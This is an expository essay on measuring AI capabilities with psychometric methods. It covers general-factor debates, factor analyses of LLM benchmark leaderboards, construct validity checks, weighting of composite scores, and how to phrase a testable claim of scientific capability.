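Process overlap theory, proposed in 2016, explains the correlations without a general ability. According to the theory, every test draws on several mental processes. Some, such as keeping attention on the task, matter for many kinds of test, while others matter mainly for tests with words or mainly for tests with shapes. Tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes. In this account, *g* results from the correlations rather than causing them.

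For example, suppose there are six independent processes with equal variance, and literature use, data analysis, coding and experimental design are each the sum of three of them. Each process contributes to exactly two skills, and every pair of skills shares one process. Every pair therefore correlates at 1/3, all three products are 1/9, and a general factor with a loading of 0.58 on each skill fits perfectly. Yet nothing in the example could be a general ability, because no process affects more than two of the four skills. Researchers have also simulated data to match process overlap theory, with no process common to all the tests, and a standard model with a strong general factor still fitted the data.

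In the full theory, attention acts as a bottleneck rather than simply adding to the other processes. Someone who cannot stay focused will fail verbal and spatial items alike, however good they are with words or shapes. This would explain why test scores correlate more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers.

On this view, IQ is an index of different abilities, like an index of a country's competitiveness. Narrower abilities, such as verbal ability, can still be real causes of test performance. Human intelligence therefore has the Type II structure in this theory, with reflective abilities below and a formative total above.

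Another explanation, the mutualism model, is that abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child guess what new words mean. The abilities come to correlate even though they have no common cause. The total score is again an index, and a different set of tests would define a different index.

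Supporters of *g* can reply that different test batteries, if diverse enough, yield practically the same general factor. This finding does not settle the matter, because one would expect it whether the batteries all measured the same ability or every large battery drew on much the same processes.

#### The same data under both models

Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, fitted both models to the same data from 278 students. The students had taken two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. In one they matched photographs of eyes to emotions, and in the other they answered questions about characters in short stories. Their mathematics, English and reading scores on the ACT, a US college admissions test, stood in for *g*.

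The effect of *g* on theory of mind was 0.57 in the reflective model and 0.56 in the formative one, and both models fitted well. However, the correlations of mathematics with English and reading imply a loading of about 0.72 on a reflective *g*, while mathematics contributed almost nothing to the formative *g*. Mathematics correlated at 0.20 and 0.24 with the two theory-of-mind tests, but the published correlations imply that this association disappears once English and reading are held constant.

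The two models lead to different explanations. Coyle and colleagues had earlier analysed part of the same data with a reflective *g* and concluded that differences in theory of mind were due to "not much more than *g*". Navarro and colleagues think language ability accounts for most of the association.

They prefer the formative account, but they say that comparing fit cannot settle the choice between models that rest on different philosophical positions. Fit would not have supported their preference anyway, since the reflective model did slightly better on both reported indices that penalise extra parameters. With a different outcome, such as engineering grades, mathematics would presumably have had a larger formative weight.

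### General factors in benchmark scores

Hendrycks and colleagues based their AGI score on a theory of human abilities but left out its general factor. Researchers who analyse AI benchmarks, however, keep finding one. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues tested six structures on more than 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover instruction following, mixed reasoning, competition mathematics, difficult science questions, "soft" reasoning, and broad knowledge. The benchmarks contain too many items to analyse at once, so the team repeatedly drew samples of items and averaged the results.

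The table gives two of their measures. RMSEA measures misfit, so lower is better. AUC measures how well each structure predicts responses that the analysts held back. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | What connects the benchmarks | RMSEA | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent factors | Nothing | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | The general factor affects every item directly | 0.06 | 0.90 |
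| Second-order | The general factor affects the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | The benchmark factors correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | The general factor affects every item, beside separate benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | As in bifactor, but the benchmark factors correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The second-order structure is Type I with benchmarks in place of skills. It uses six loadings to reproduce the fifteen correlations between benchmark factors, whereas all fifteen are free in the correlated-factors structure. Both have an RMSEA of 0.05, so the nine restrictions seem to worsen the fit very little. The second-order structure also predicts the held-out responses much better, probably because the freer structure overfits. These results support a general factor over these six benchmarks.

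Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which drops Type I's assumption that the general ability affects items only through the skills. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 on coding, and coding has a loading of 0.7 on the general ability. Then 31% of the item's variance comes from the general ability, 33% comes from the specific part of coding, and 36% is unique to the item. In a second-order model, the ratio of the first two shares must be the same for every coding item, while a bifactor model lets it vary by item. *A Tutorial on Hierarchical Factor Analysis* (2022), from the psychology research methods blog Replication Index, warns against calling the unique share "error", because it may be meaningful variance that no other item shares.

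None of the six structures fully explained the data. Some pairs of items remained correlated after the analysts accounted for the general and benchmark factors, and all six structures underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks correlate. When the team assigned items to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well. Good fit is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark's items measure one skill, which is a problem for the lower level of both Type I and Type II.

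The general factor also leaves out differences that matter to users. Models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on the part of instruction following that the general factor does not explain (estimate +1.82), but lower on the corresponding part of soft reasoning (estimate −1.03). The first estimate was very stable across the item samples, but the second was much less stable. If tuning worked only through a general ability, it would not raise one benchmark factor and lower another.

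A developer's choice between a general factor and an average matters most at the top of a ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, after controlling for their size, tuning and contributors, the order resembled the original leaderboard (rank correlation of 0.86), but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there.

Hardy and colleagues drew composite versions of three of the structures, with the causal direction reversed, but reported fit only for the latent versions. The study therefore does not compare reflective with formative upper levels.

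### Model size and release date

If the general factor is not an ability, it may be something developers can observe directly, such as a model's size (its number of adjustable parameters). Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the same leaderboard, using 19 reasoning tasks. Scores on the tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. A curve based on model size explained 47% of the variance in that factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

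He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. His preferred model includes size explicitly and transforms the scores to allow for slower progress near the bottom and top of a scale. It has no dominant factor, and its three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

But his comparison suggests that size is only part of the explanation. A model with transformed scores and no size term had almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor whether or not the model included size. The correlation was also still 0.48 after the adjustment, which leaves a good deal that size does not explain.

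In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied newer models and used release date in place of model size, which most of their developers do not publish. The scores came from a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. The main analysis covers the 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Zhu's first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variance in that factor. After Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

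The share of variance explained by one factor, 74.5%, also depends partly on how many factors the analyst chooses to extract. All the standard criteria called for one factor, but Zhu extracted three because the share would be 100% by definition with only one. Earlier studies that Zhu cites found three factors across 29 models and eight across 60, using different tasks and different rules for when to stop extracting factors.

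The choice of tests also matters. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Their data also came from Artificial Analysis, so this does not independently confirm Zhu's result. They then gave ten models tests adapted from human neuropsychology. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but a test of visual pattern reasoning correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the test may be more closely related to the benchmarks than it appears. If the low correlation is real, a suite with more tests of this kind would have a weaker general factor.

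Adjusting for size or date cannot settle what the general factor is, because the factor would shrink whether or not it reflects a general ability. If larger models have more general ability, and that ability improves every skill, then removing the effect of size also removes much of the general ability. If size instead improves each skill separately, the same adjustment removes a correlation that no general ability produced.

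### Whether one score is enough for prediction

Zhu also tested the general factor by prediction. Four of the twelve benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu then held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors for each training sample so that the scores being predicted could not influence them.

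The best-fitting method explained 77.1% of the variance in the held-out scores when it used the average, and 80.8% when it used three factors. The squared error fell by 0.037 on standardised scores, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions improved clearly on three of the four economic benchmarks. This result comes from linear methods, which predict with a weighted sum. The average did better than the factors with tree-based methods, which split the models into groups by their scores, but these methods predicted less accurately overall.

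The gain is small but useful evidence that one average misses something. The three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the gain does not show that the economic benchmarks measure a separate capability. Some of the gain may come from better weights rather than additional abilities, since the average counted all eleven benchmarks equally.

Even if there are several abilities, the result does not favour Type II over Type I. In a Type I model, each skill has a specific part that the general ability does not explain, so several skill scores can predict better than one general score. The result counts only against the simpler idea that benchmarks measure only one ability.

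### Differences between models and causes within a model

All these studies compare different models, but developers often want to know how a single model will change, such as whether improving its coding will also improve its literature use. Comparisons between individuals can be a poor guide to changes within an individual. For example, experienced typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, but a typist who tries to go faster usually makes more mistakes.

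Suppose a laboratory doubles its budget for every new AI model and spends the money on separate training data for each of the four scientific skills. Improving one skill does not improve the others. If the budget explains 64% of the variance in each skill, every pair of skills correlates at 0.64 and all three products are 0.41. A Type I model fits perfectly, with loadings of 0.8, but the "general ability" is the laboratory's budget. Among AI models with the same budget, the skills are uncorrelated.

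If the laboratory then trains an existing model on more coding data, the model's literature use stays the same. A developer who relied on the correlation of 0.64 would have expected literature use to improve by 0.64 standard deviations for each standard deviation gained in coding. But someone who knows only that an unfamiliar model codes well can still reasonably use the correlation to predict that it also uses literature well, because the model probably had a large budget.

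Copying produces correlations in a similar way. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified versions or mergers of a few base models. These models inherit strengths and weaknesses together, so a thousand entries provide much less information about how skills relate than a thousand separately trained models would.

Kearns accepts that his data do not rigorously show that capabilities cause benchmark scores. He suggests that future studies intervene in the models, for example by altering the internal circuits linked to a capability.

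Interventions could also test the rival model more directly. Given the loadings in the first column of the earlier table, anything that raises general ability by half a standard deviation should raise literature use by 0.45, data analysis by 0.40, coding by 0.35 and experimental design by 0.30. If many different kinds of training improved the skills in roughly these proportions, apart from extra gains in the skill they targeted, a general ability would explain the results well. If coding practice helped mainly with data analysis, and practice reading papers helped mainly with experimental design, overlapping processes would be a better explanation, even if the correlations between models were identical.

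## Validating a claim about broad capability

A developer who says that a system has strong scientific capability is claiming that the test items measure the four skills, that the four skills cover scientific capability, that the weights are reasonable, and that the total score indicates how well the system would do real scientific work. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

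MacKenzie and colleagues set out a ten-step validation procedure that starts with defining the construct and ends with publishing norms, the distribution of scores used to interpret a single score. They treat reflective-formative constructs as a separate case, with different checks for each level. The table adapts their procedure to AI and adds a row on weights, because they expect researchers to estimate the weights from data.

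| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The items measure a skill | Different tests of the skill agree more with one another than with tests of other skills | Tests agree mainly when they share a format |
| The skills cover the capability | A theory behind the list, and named people who approved it | Systems with high scores on every skill fail whole tasks for a reason not on the list |
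| The weights are reasonable | The ranking survives other defensible weights | The ranking reverses |
| The total is useful | It predicts success on whole tasks nearly as well as the separate skills do | The separate skills predict much better |

The first step is to define the capability. MacKenzie and colleagues say the definition should name both a property and the thing that has it. For AI, that thing may be a model by itself or a model with particular tools and effort setting. The effort setting alone can change a score a great deal, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index.

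### Tests of the same skill

A developer can check the items before any system answers them. MacKenzie and colleagues recommend giving raters a grid with a skill definition at the top of each column and an item in each row. The raters score how well each item captures each skill, from 1 to 5. If an item about repairing a statistics script gets 5 for coding and 4 for data analysis, the developer should rewrite or drop it. An extra column can cover something the test should not measure, such as following an output format.

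The next check uses scores and comes from the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who proposed in 1959 that tests of one concept by different methods should agree strongly, and more strongly than tests of different concepts. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 covered seven safety concepts. The team assigned each benchmark to a concept, ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings.

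They first dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median model, and four on which scores depended too much on answer format. The instructions for bAbI, one of the format-dependent benchmarks, require a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled items have two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

On the remaining 48 benchmarks, rankings for different capabilities often correlated as strongly as rankings for the same capability, except for summarisation. Desai and colleagues also compared individual answers on 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers from one shared ability and from a separate ability for each benchmark. The table gives the average gain in AUC from using separate abilities. A gain near zero means one ability predicts about as well as two.

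| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal of harmful requests | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helped less than separating the reasoning benchmarks from one another, so a developer who reported reasoning and knowledge as two skills would have little evidence that they differ. The last row suggests that the method can detect a difference between skills, although part of that gain may come from caution, which could raise an AI model's refusal score and lower its over-refusal score. A statistical model with one shared ability cannot represent these opposite effects.

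The finding does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same skill, because training may improve both together. Zhu found that release date alone explained about half of the variance in a general factor. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove such a factor and suggest doing so in future work. They also left out multi-turn tasks, so the results do not cover agentic skills.

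#### Agreement that comes from the format

Desai and colleagues then used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to compare how strongly a shared concept and a shared format predict agreement between two benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers graded by a language model. A shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the team reduced the formats to two categories, graded by a language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

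The second result is weaker than it looks because the effect of the grader is hard to separate from the effect of the concept being measured. Going by the study's list of scoring methods, every benchmark in this comparison graded by a language model tested refusal, and only one refusal benchmark used another format. The results on bias are better evidence. Scores for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed more than scores for gender bias on different benchmarks.

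A benchmark can also have the wrong label. BBQ is a bias test. In one example, the model is told only that Maria and John go to the gym together, and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

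Each of the four scientific skills therefore needs at least two tests, in different formats. If a language model grades all the literature answers and software checks all the code, a difference between the literature and coding scores may reflect only the difference in grading.

MacKenzie and colleagues suggest a strict test of whether two constructs are distinct. The constructs should correlate at less than 0.71, which means they share less than half their variance. Failing this test is a bigger problem for a profile of separate skill scores than for a total score. If coding and data analysis correlate at 0.95 across systems, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the ranking by total score. But listing both scores in a profile makes them look like two separate findings when they contain little more than one.

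These checks apply only within a skill. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not correlate. The skills that make up scientific capability need not correlate either. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark authors define their target as a composite. Weak agreement between two benchmarks with the same name may therefore only mean that their authors chose different parts.

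#### Changing one skill at a time

Correlations don't show what causes the scores, but an experiment can test this. MacKenzie and colleagues describe one from 1969, in which Ralph Stogdill tested a leadership questionnaire. He filmed actors playing leaders with different styles and asked viewers to rate them. The ratings generally matched the role, so the same actor got different ratings in different roles, and different actors got similar ratings in the same role.

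For a reflective-formative construct, MacKenzie and colleagues recommend manipulating each part separately rather than the whole. A tester could remove a system's search tool, which should lower its scores on every test of finding papers without changing its coding scores. Extra training in data analysis should likewise raise its scores on all the data-analysis tests.

### The list of skills

Sometimes a list is complete by construction. MacKenzie and colleagues cite a measure of how often parents watch television with their children. It has one item each for weekdays, Saturdays and Sundays, which together cover the whole week.

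Science has no such calendar, so the developer needs a theory of what scientific work involves. One theory might list the stages of a project: choosing a question, reading, designing a study, carrying it out, analysing the results and writing them up. By that theory, the four-skill list leaves out choosing the question and writing up the results. The developer can add these skills or use a narrower name, such as "research support".

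MacKenzie and colleagues advise reviewing earlier definitions, interviewing practitioners and considering whether dropping each part would narrow the construct in an important way. The answers depend on who is asked, since a panel of chemists would probably include laboratory technique, which a panel of software engineers might never think of. The developer should therefore name the panel and publish its disagreements. A second panel could also list the skills independently, and any skill on only one list would need an argument for or against including it.

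Statistics are a poor substitute for this. One index that MacKenzie and colleagues recommend is the adequacy coefficient, the average squared correlation between the parts and the whole, which they would like to exceed 0.50. For an equally weighted sum of four skills with equal variances, where every pair correlates at r, it works out as

(1 + 3r) / 4

If the skills are uncorrelated, the coefficient is only 0.25, and it reaches 0.50 when r is one third. Four essential but unrelated skills would therefore fail, while four near-copies of a coding test would pass easily. The threshold requires the skills to correlate, although the formative model does not. MacKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on the coefficient and no consensus about its use.

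Whole tasks provide a better check, because the records of failed projects can reveal a skill that the list leaves out.

### Rankings under other weights

A developer can state a range of weights that informed people would accept and check which conclusions hold across the whole range, because nobody can prove that experimental design deserves exactly a quarter of the total weight.

Take systems A and B again. A scores 90 on three skills and 30 on experimental design, and B scores 75 on all four. If w is the weight of experimental design, then

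A's total − B's total = 90(1 − w) + 30w − 75 = 15 − 60w

A leads if w is below 0.25, and B leads if it is above. If the experts accept any w from 0.15 to 0.40, A could be anywhere from 6 points ahead of B to 9 points behind, so the developer has no basis for ranking one above the other. System C matches or beats A on every skill, so the developer can still rank C above A.

The calculation remains easy with more skills and a separate range for each weight. The difference between two totals is linear in the weights, so its largest and smallest values occur at corners of the permitted region. If the difference has the same sign at every corner, the ranking holds throughout the region.

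Varying the weights does not test whether the developer should add the scores at all. MacKenzie and colleagues distinguish constructs whose parts can make up for one another from constructs that need every part. For the second kind, such as the credibility of a source, which takes both expertise and trustworthiness, they suggest multiplying the parts. With scores as fractions, A gets 0.9³ × 0.3 = 0.22 and B gets 0.75⁴ = 0.32. If a bad design ruins a project however good the analysis is, B is the better choice, but an equally weighted sum doesn't show this because it gives both systems 75.

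### Predicting whole tasks from cheap ones

Whole tasks are expensive to run. At the prices in *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real software, costs about $595 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most single-answer test items cost less than two cents each. *PACE* therefore tries to predict agentic scores from items in 19 cheaper benchmarks, which cover abilities such as planning, tool calling and reasoning.

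The method has three main steps:

1. It selects 100 items from a pool of almost 60,000. Some are the items whose scores best match the models' ranking on the agentic benchmark. The others must also capture a large share of the general variation in the pool.
2. It fits a regression from the models' scores on the selected items to their agentic scores. To allow for chance in the agentic results, it repeatedly redraws the agentic tasks at random and fits the regression to all the resulting averages.
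3. It combines the predictions from the two groups of items.

Song and colleagues tested 14 models. For each model, they selected items and fitted the regression using the other 13, then predicted the held-out model's score.

| Agentic benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA: research questions that need tools and web browsing | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
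| SWE-bench Verified: software repair | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal: software repair with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench: writing tests that expose a bug | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

This is impressive for 100 short items. Getting equally good predictions from a random subset of the agentic tasks cost about 100 times as much. A developer could use the method as it is to decide which training run to evaluate fully.

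SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but the weakest rank correlation, 0.67, probably because the 14 models scored close together on it. With so few models, that figure is compatible with true values from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. It also depends on the method, falling to 0.39 when tasks are not randomly redrawn. All the agentic scores came from one agent framework, OpenHands, so they describe models running in that software. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for new kinds of model and recommend refreshing the calibration set periodically.

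#### Why prediction does not identify the parts

Of the 100 items that predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 test image understanding, although the benchmark contains only text. Only seven test code generation. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding items, so those items did not separate strong models from weak ones, while the visual puzzles did.

Scores on visual puzzles can predict how well models repair software because strong developers happen to produce models that are good at both, even though repairing software doesn't consist mostly of solving visual puzzles. If a developer removed a model's ability to process images, its predicted repair score would collapse, but it would repair text-only bugs as well as before. Removing its ability to write code would leave it unable to repair anything, yet the prediction might hardly change.

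Chance also affects which items the method picks. With 13 models and 60,000 items, more than 400 items would have a correlation with the target of at least 0.7 in absolute value even if none were really related to it. Testing on held-out models guards against chance inflating the measured accuracy, but not against reading too much into the list of selected items, which Song and colleagues present as a profile of the abilities each benchmark demands.

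#### The total against the separate skills

PACE fits its own weights for each benchmark, so its success does not support an equally weighted total of four skills. To test that total, a developer would use it to predict success on whole projects, then compare those predictions with ones made from the four separate scores.

With unlimited data the total cannot win, because the separate scores contain everything in it. The most it can do is tie. With few systems it can win, because a regression on four skills has four slopes to estimate and a regression on the total has one. If the scores are normally distributed and there are n systems, the expected squared error for a new system is proportional to

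unexplained variance / (n − p − 2)

where p is the number of predictors. With 18 systems, the separate skills predict better only if they leave at least 20% less variance unexplained than the total does. With 100 systems, 3% is enough. A total that wins in a small sample may therefore owe its success to the shortage of data.

MacKenzie and colleagues describe a related check, in which a skill is given a direct effect on the outcome in addition to the total's effect. If coding still helps predict success once the total is known, the total gives coding too little weight for that outcome. They would tolerate a modest direct effect if the total's own effect is much larger. This is more lenient than the proportionality constraint and suits an index better. A total that captures 90% of what the four skills can predict is useful, as long as the developer publishes that percentage.

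### Two proposals for defining a capability

None of these tests can begin until somebody has said what the capability is. Two recent proposals go about this differently.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) would define a capability by its place in a nomological network, a set of expected connections among constructs and observations. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the idea in 1955. Reasoning, for example, should be associated with success at continuing sequences, correlate with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. The developer first draws the network, then builds and checks a benchmark for each narrow task, weights and combines the task scores, and compares the observed correlations with the expected ones.

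Freiesleben prefers this to Denny Borsboom's causal account, in which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben finds the causal account hard to defend for language models, because researchers have mostly traced narrow behaviours, rather than abilities as broad as reasoning, to mechanisms inside the models. A third account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, evaluates the conclusions people draw from scores. Freiesleben thinks it gives too little help in working out what the construct is.

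The argument creates a difficulty for the lower level of a reflective-formative claim, where a skill is said to cause the answers to its items and so must be a real attribute. The upper level does not require a real attribute, since an index is only a summary. A developer who accepts Freiesleben's doubts should either claim only that scores on the items are correlated, or support the causal claim with experiments on one skill at a time.

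Predictions of no correlation may also fail for AI systems, since nearly all their benchmark scores rise together. When results contradict the network, either the tests or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben thinks we should often suspect the benchmarks first, because developers have validated them so poorly. Blaming the benchmark is reasonable once or twice, but if a developer does it every time, no result can refute the theory, so it is better to decide beforehand which results would count against it.

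Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state a theory of capability, meaning a model of how ability produces answers. Averaging correct answers is one such theory, and item-response and cognitive diagnostic models are others. To show why the choice of theory matters, they applied four theories to the same answers from seven open language models. In a cognitive diagnostic model, poor results at recommending films counted against social reasoning. Another model added world knowledge as a possible cause of the same failures, and it gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

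They also propose an Evaluation Card with four entries: what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation the evaluator averages over or holds fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory. The third entry matters for error bars because a benchmark usually has one wording per question, and the same people or process tend to produce all the wordings. The effects of style may therefore shift many answers in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

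Jo and Wilson argue that interpretation and prediction serve different purposes and that evaluators need both, in response to the objection that evaluators should care only about predicting real outcomes. PACE, for example, forecasts well but gives a misleading picture of what software repair consists of.

The two proposals are compatible and help with different parts of a claim. A theory of how answers arise is most useful for linking items to skills, where the developer has to decide what a wrong answer counts against. A network is most useful for the total computed from the skills, because it specifies what that total should predict. Neither determines the weights, which still have to come from the intended use.

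### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a developer announces that system H has strong scientific capability. With invented numbers, a version that others could check might read:

> In November 2026, system H (this model version with a search tool, a coding environment and the high effort setting) scored 72 out of 100 on our index of computational biology research. The index is the plain average of literature use (81), data analysis (78), coding (76) and experimental design (53). A panel of eight biologists, named in the appendix, chose these skills. The margin of error is ±4 points, and the index stays between 68 and 75 if each weight varies from 0.15 to 0.40. The index is meant for choosing systems to try on projects in which the system proposes a design and a biologist approves it. We expect H to complete at least half of such projects, and we will withdraw this claim if it completes 40 or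 fewer of 100 new ones.

The margin of error assumes 100 items per skill and a standard error of 4 points for each skill score. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 4/√4 = 2 points and a 95% margin of about 4 points. The range for the weights comes from calculating the index at the most extreme weights allowed. The index is highest when literature use gets 0.40, data analysis 0.30 and the other two skills 0.15 each, and lowest when experimental design gets 0.40, coding 0.30 and the other two 0.15 each.

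The revised claim omits the word "strong" because it means something only in relation to other systems or to a job. Norms could provide the comparison with other systems, but MacKenzie and colleagues note that norms change and need a date, and norms for AI may be out of date within months. An expected success rate on a stated kind of project stays informative for longer.

The limit of 40 allows for some bad luck. A system that really completes half of such projects would complete 40 or fewer out of 100 only about 3% of the time. The test detects large shortfalls well but often misses small ones. If H's true rate were 35%, it would fail about 87% of the time, but at 45% it would fail only about 18% of the time. A developer who needs to detect the smaller shortfall has to test the system on more projects.

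A failure would refute the expectation about projects, but the average of the four scores would still be 72. The developer would then have to find out whether the problem was in the items, the list or the weights, and should start with the individual scores and the records of the failed projects.

### When to publish only the profile

A total score is worth publishing when it has a known use that determines, at least roughly, how much strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. A general public announcement has no such use. Its readers may want a literature-search tool, a programmer or a designer of experiments, and the four separate scores are more useful to all of them than the average is.

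The profile should also replace the total when the main conclusion depends on which defensible weights are chosen, as it does for A and B, or when one skill is a requirement. For example, a laboratory that wants to run H without a biologist's approval needs a minimum score for experimental design, and no coding score, however high, should make up for a score below that minimum.

Sometimes the developer has no results from whole tasks. It can still report the average, labelled as an average of four test scores, but nobody has yet checked whether the average is related to how well a system does science.
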